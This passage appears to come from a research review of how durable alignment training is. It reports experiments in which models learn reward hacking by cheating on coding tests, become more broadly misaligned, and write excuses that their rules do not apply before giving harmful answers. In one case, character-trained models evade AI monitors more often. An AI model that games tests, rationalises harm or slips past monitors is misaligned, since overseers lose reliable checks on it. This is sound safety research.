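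The experiment used Llama 3.3 70B and about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens. The reinforcement learning consisted of 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which a model could pass only by cheating. Nearly every run with the documents learned to do so. The researchers then combined ten measures of misalignment into one score for each run:

| Preparation | Runs | Misalignment score after learning to cheat |
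|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Documents that approve of cheating | 4 | 0.37 to 0.55 |

The two ranges don't overlap, so the documents probably made the spread worse. Putting the same message in the prompt during training kept misalignment close to the level of models that never learned to cheat.

Documents could influence the outcome when they introduced a new idea. A second experiment used about 19,000 documents stating that models which cheat tend to judge actions by their consequences. After learning to cheat, a model trained on these documents reasoned that way more often, while a model trained without them did not. The study concludes that documents can add an association more easily than they can break an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that a model presumably picks up in pretraining. It tested only one model and one set of tasks, but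 *Alignment Pretraining* also reports that its documents failed to stop misalignment spreading from narrow harmful training.

Khursheed and colleagues prepared a model more thoroughly. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on a five-rule constitution that included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They used synthetic documents, then example answers, then reinforcement learning with an AI judge. They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests written in one style, while still penalising it for answering the same requests in plain language.

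Without the character training, the share of harmful answers to new requests in that style rose from 8% to 82% within 60 steps. The character-trained models reached 60% in that time and had roughly caught up by step 120. Continuing to reward following the constitution on some of the other prompts held the figure at 65%. A model whose constitution left out the rule against harm learned to give harmful answers about as slowly, so that rule didn't cause the delay.

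The training had a clearer effect on the models' written reasoning. The character-trained models preceded 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the untreated model. In one case, the argument was that the item was "just a small weapon". A monitor that reads the reasoning could look for such excuses.

In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained the models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The untreated model's cheating rate on one benchmark rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models also learned to cheat. On one of the two coding benchmarks, AI monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats, apparently because these models cheated on tasks where cheating is harder to spot. But on short writing tasks, which were unlike the coding tasks used in training, the character-trained models cheated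 about half as often as the untreated model.

Replaying old safety data does not seem to solve this problem. About a quarter of each training step consisted of constitution questions, including some about gaming a metric, yet the models cheated on code as much as they did without them. The questions were single exchanges, so practice on whole coding tasks might have worked better. But it is probably easier to restore behaviour that a model has forgotten than to preserve behaviour that the new reward penalises.

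Khursheed and colleagues also found that giving reasons for the rules made little difference, whereas explanations had helped in Li and colleagues' work on model specs. Khursheed and colleagues justified avoiding harm on the grounds that it served American interests, and a more natural explanation might work better. They trained on each constitution only once, and they deliberately made the rewards for misbehaviour artificial. Jagadeesh and colleagues got a more encouraging result when trait training reduced the damage from bad medical advice, but they used fine-tuning rather than a reward for misbehaving.

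### How human-feedback training holds up

None of the evidence here suggests that human feedback is more durable than AI feedback. Minder and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 onwards in which fine-tuning or reinforcement learning eroded a model's aligned behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* cites 2025 work by Ji and colleagues, who found that models resist further training and tend to return to behaviour from pretraining. If that is right, it is a problem for any feedback given after pretraining, whether it comes from humans or AI.

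Ordinary chat models show the same weakness. In Dixit's experiment, even training on a public dataset of harmless tool use made Llama 3.3 leak confidential information more often. In *Shallow Beliefs*, the same model became clearly more misaligned when it learned to cheat, even without the documents. *Self-Jailbreaking* found that harmless reasoning training can lead models to persuade themselves to answer harmful requests, though a small amount of safety reasoning data prevented this.

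These are all released models, whose developers often combine human and AI feedback. The failures show that common alignment training is fragile, but they can't be attributed to human feedback specifically.

None of these studies, and apparently no other published work, trains one model on human feedback and another on AI feedback, then subjects both to the same attacks or further training. If only the labels differed, the gap in robustness might well be small. Lee and colleagues' AI judge agreed with people on most pairs of summaries, so most of the training signal was the same. Synthetic documents could make a larger difference, but no human-written set of similar size exists for comparison.

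Lee's design would be a good starting point for a direct test. Researchers would train two policies on the same response pairs, one with human labels and one with AI labels, then give both the same harmless fine-tuning, harmful fine-tuning or reward for cheating. They would need to report each policy's final safety as well as how much it fell. In Lee's results, 88% of the RLAIF policy's responses were harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF. If later training brought both down to 60%, the RLAIF policy would have lost 28 points and the RLHF policy 16, yet they would be equally safe.

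The researchers would also need to measure both policies at several points. In Khursheed and colleagues' first experiment, character training had a 22-point advantage at step 60 but almost none at step 120.
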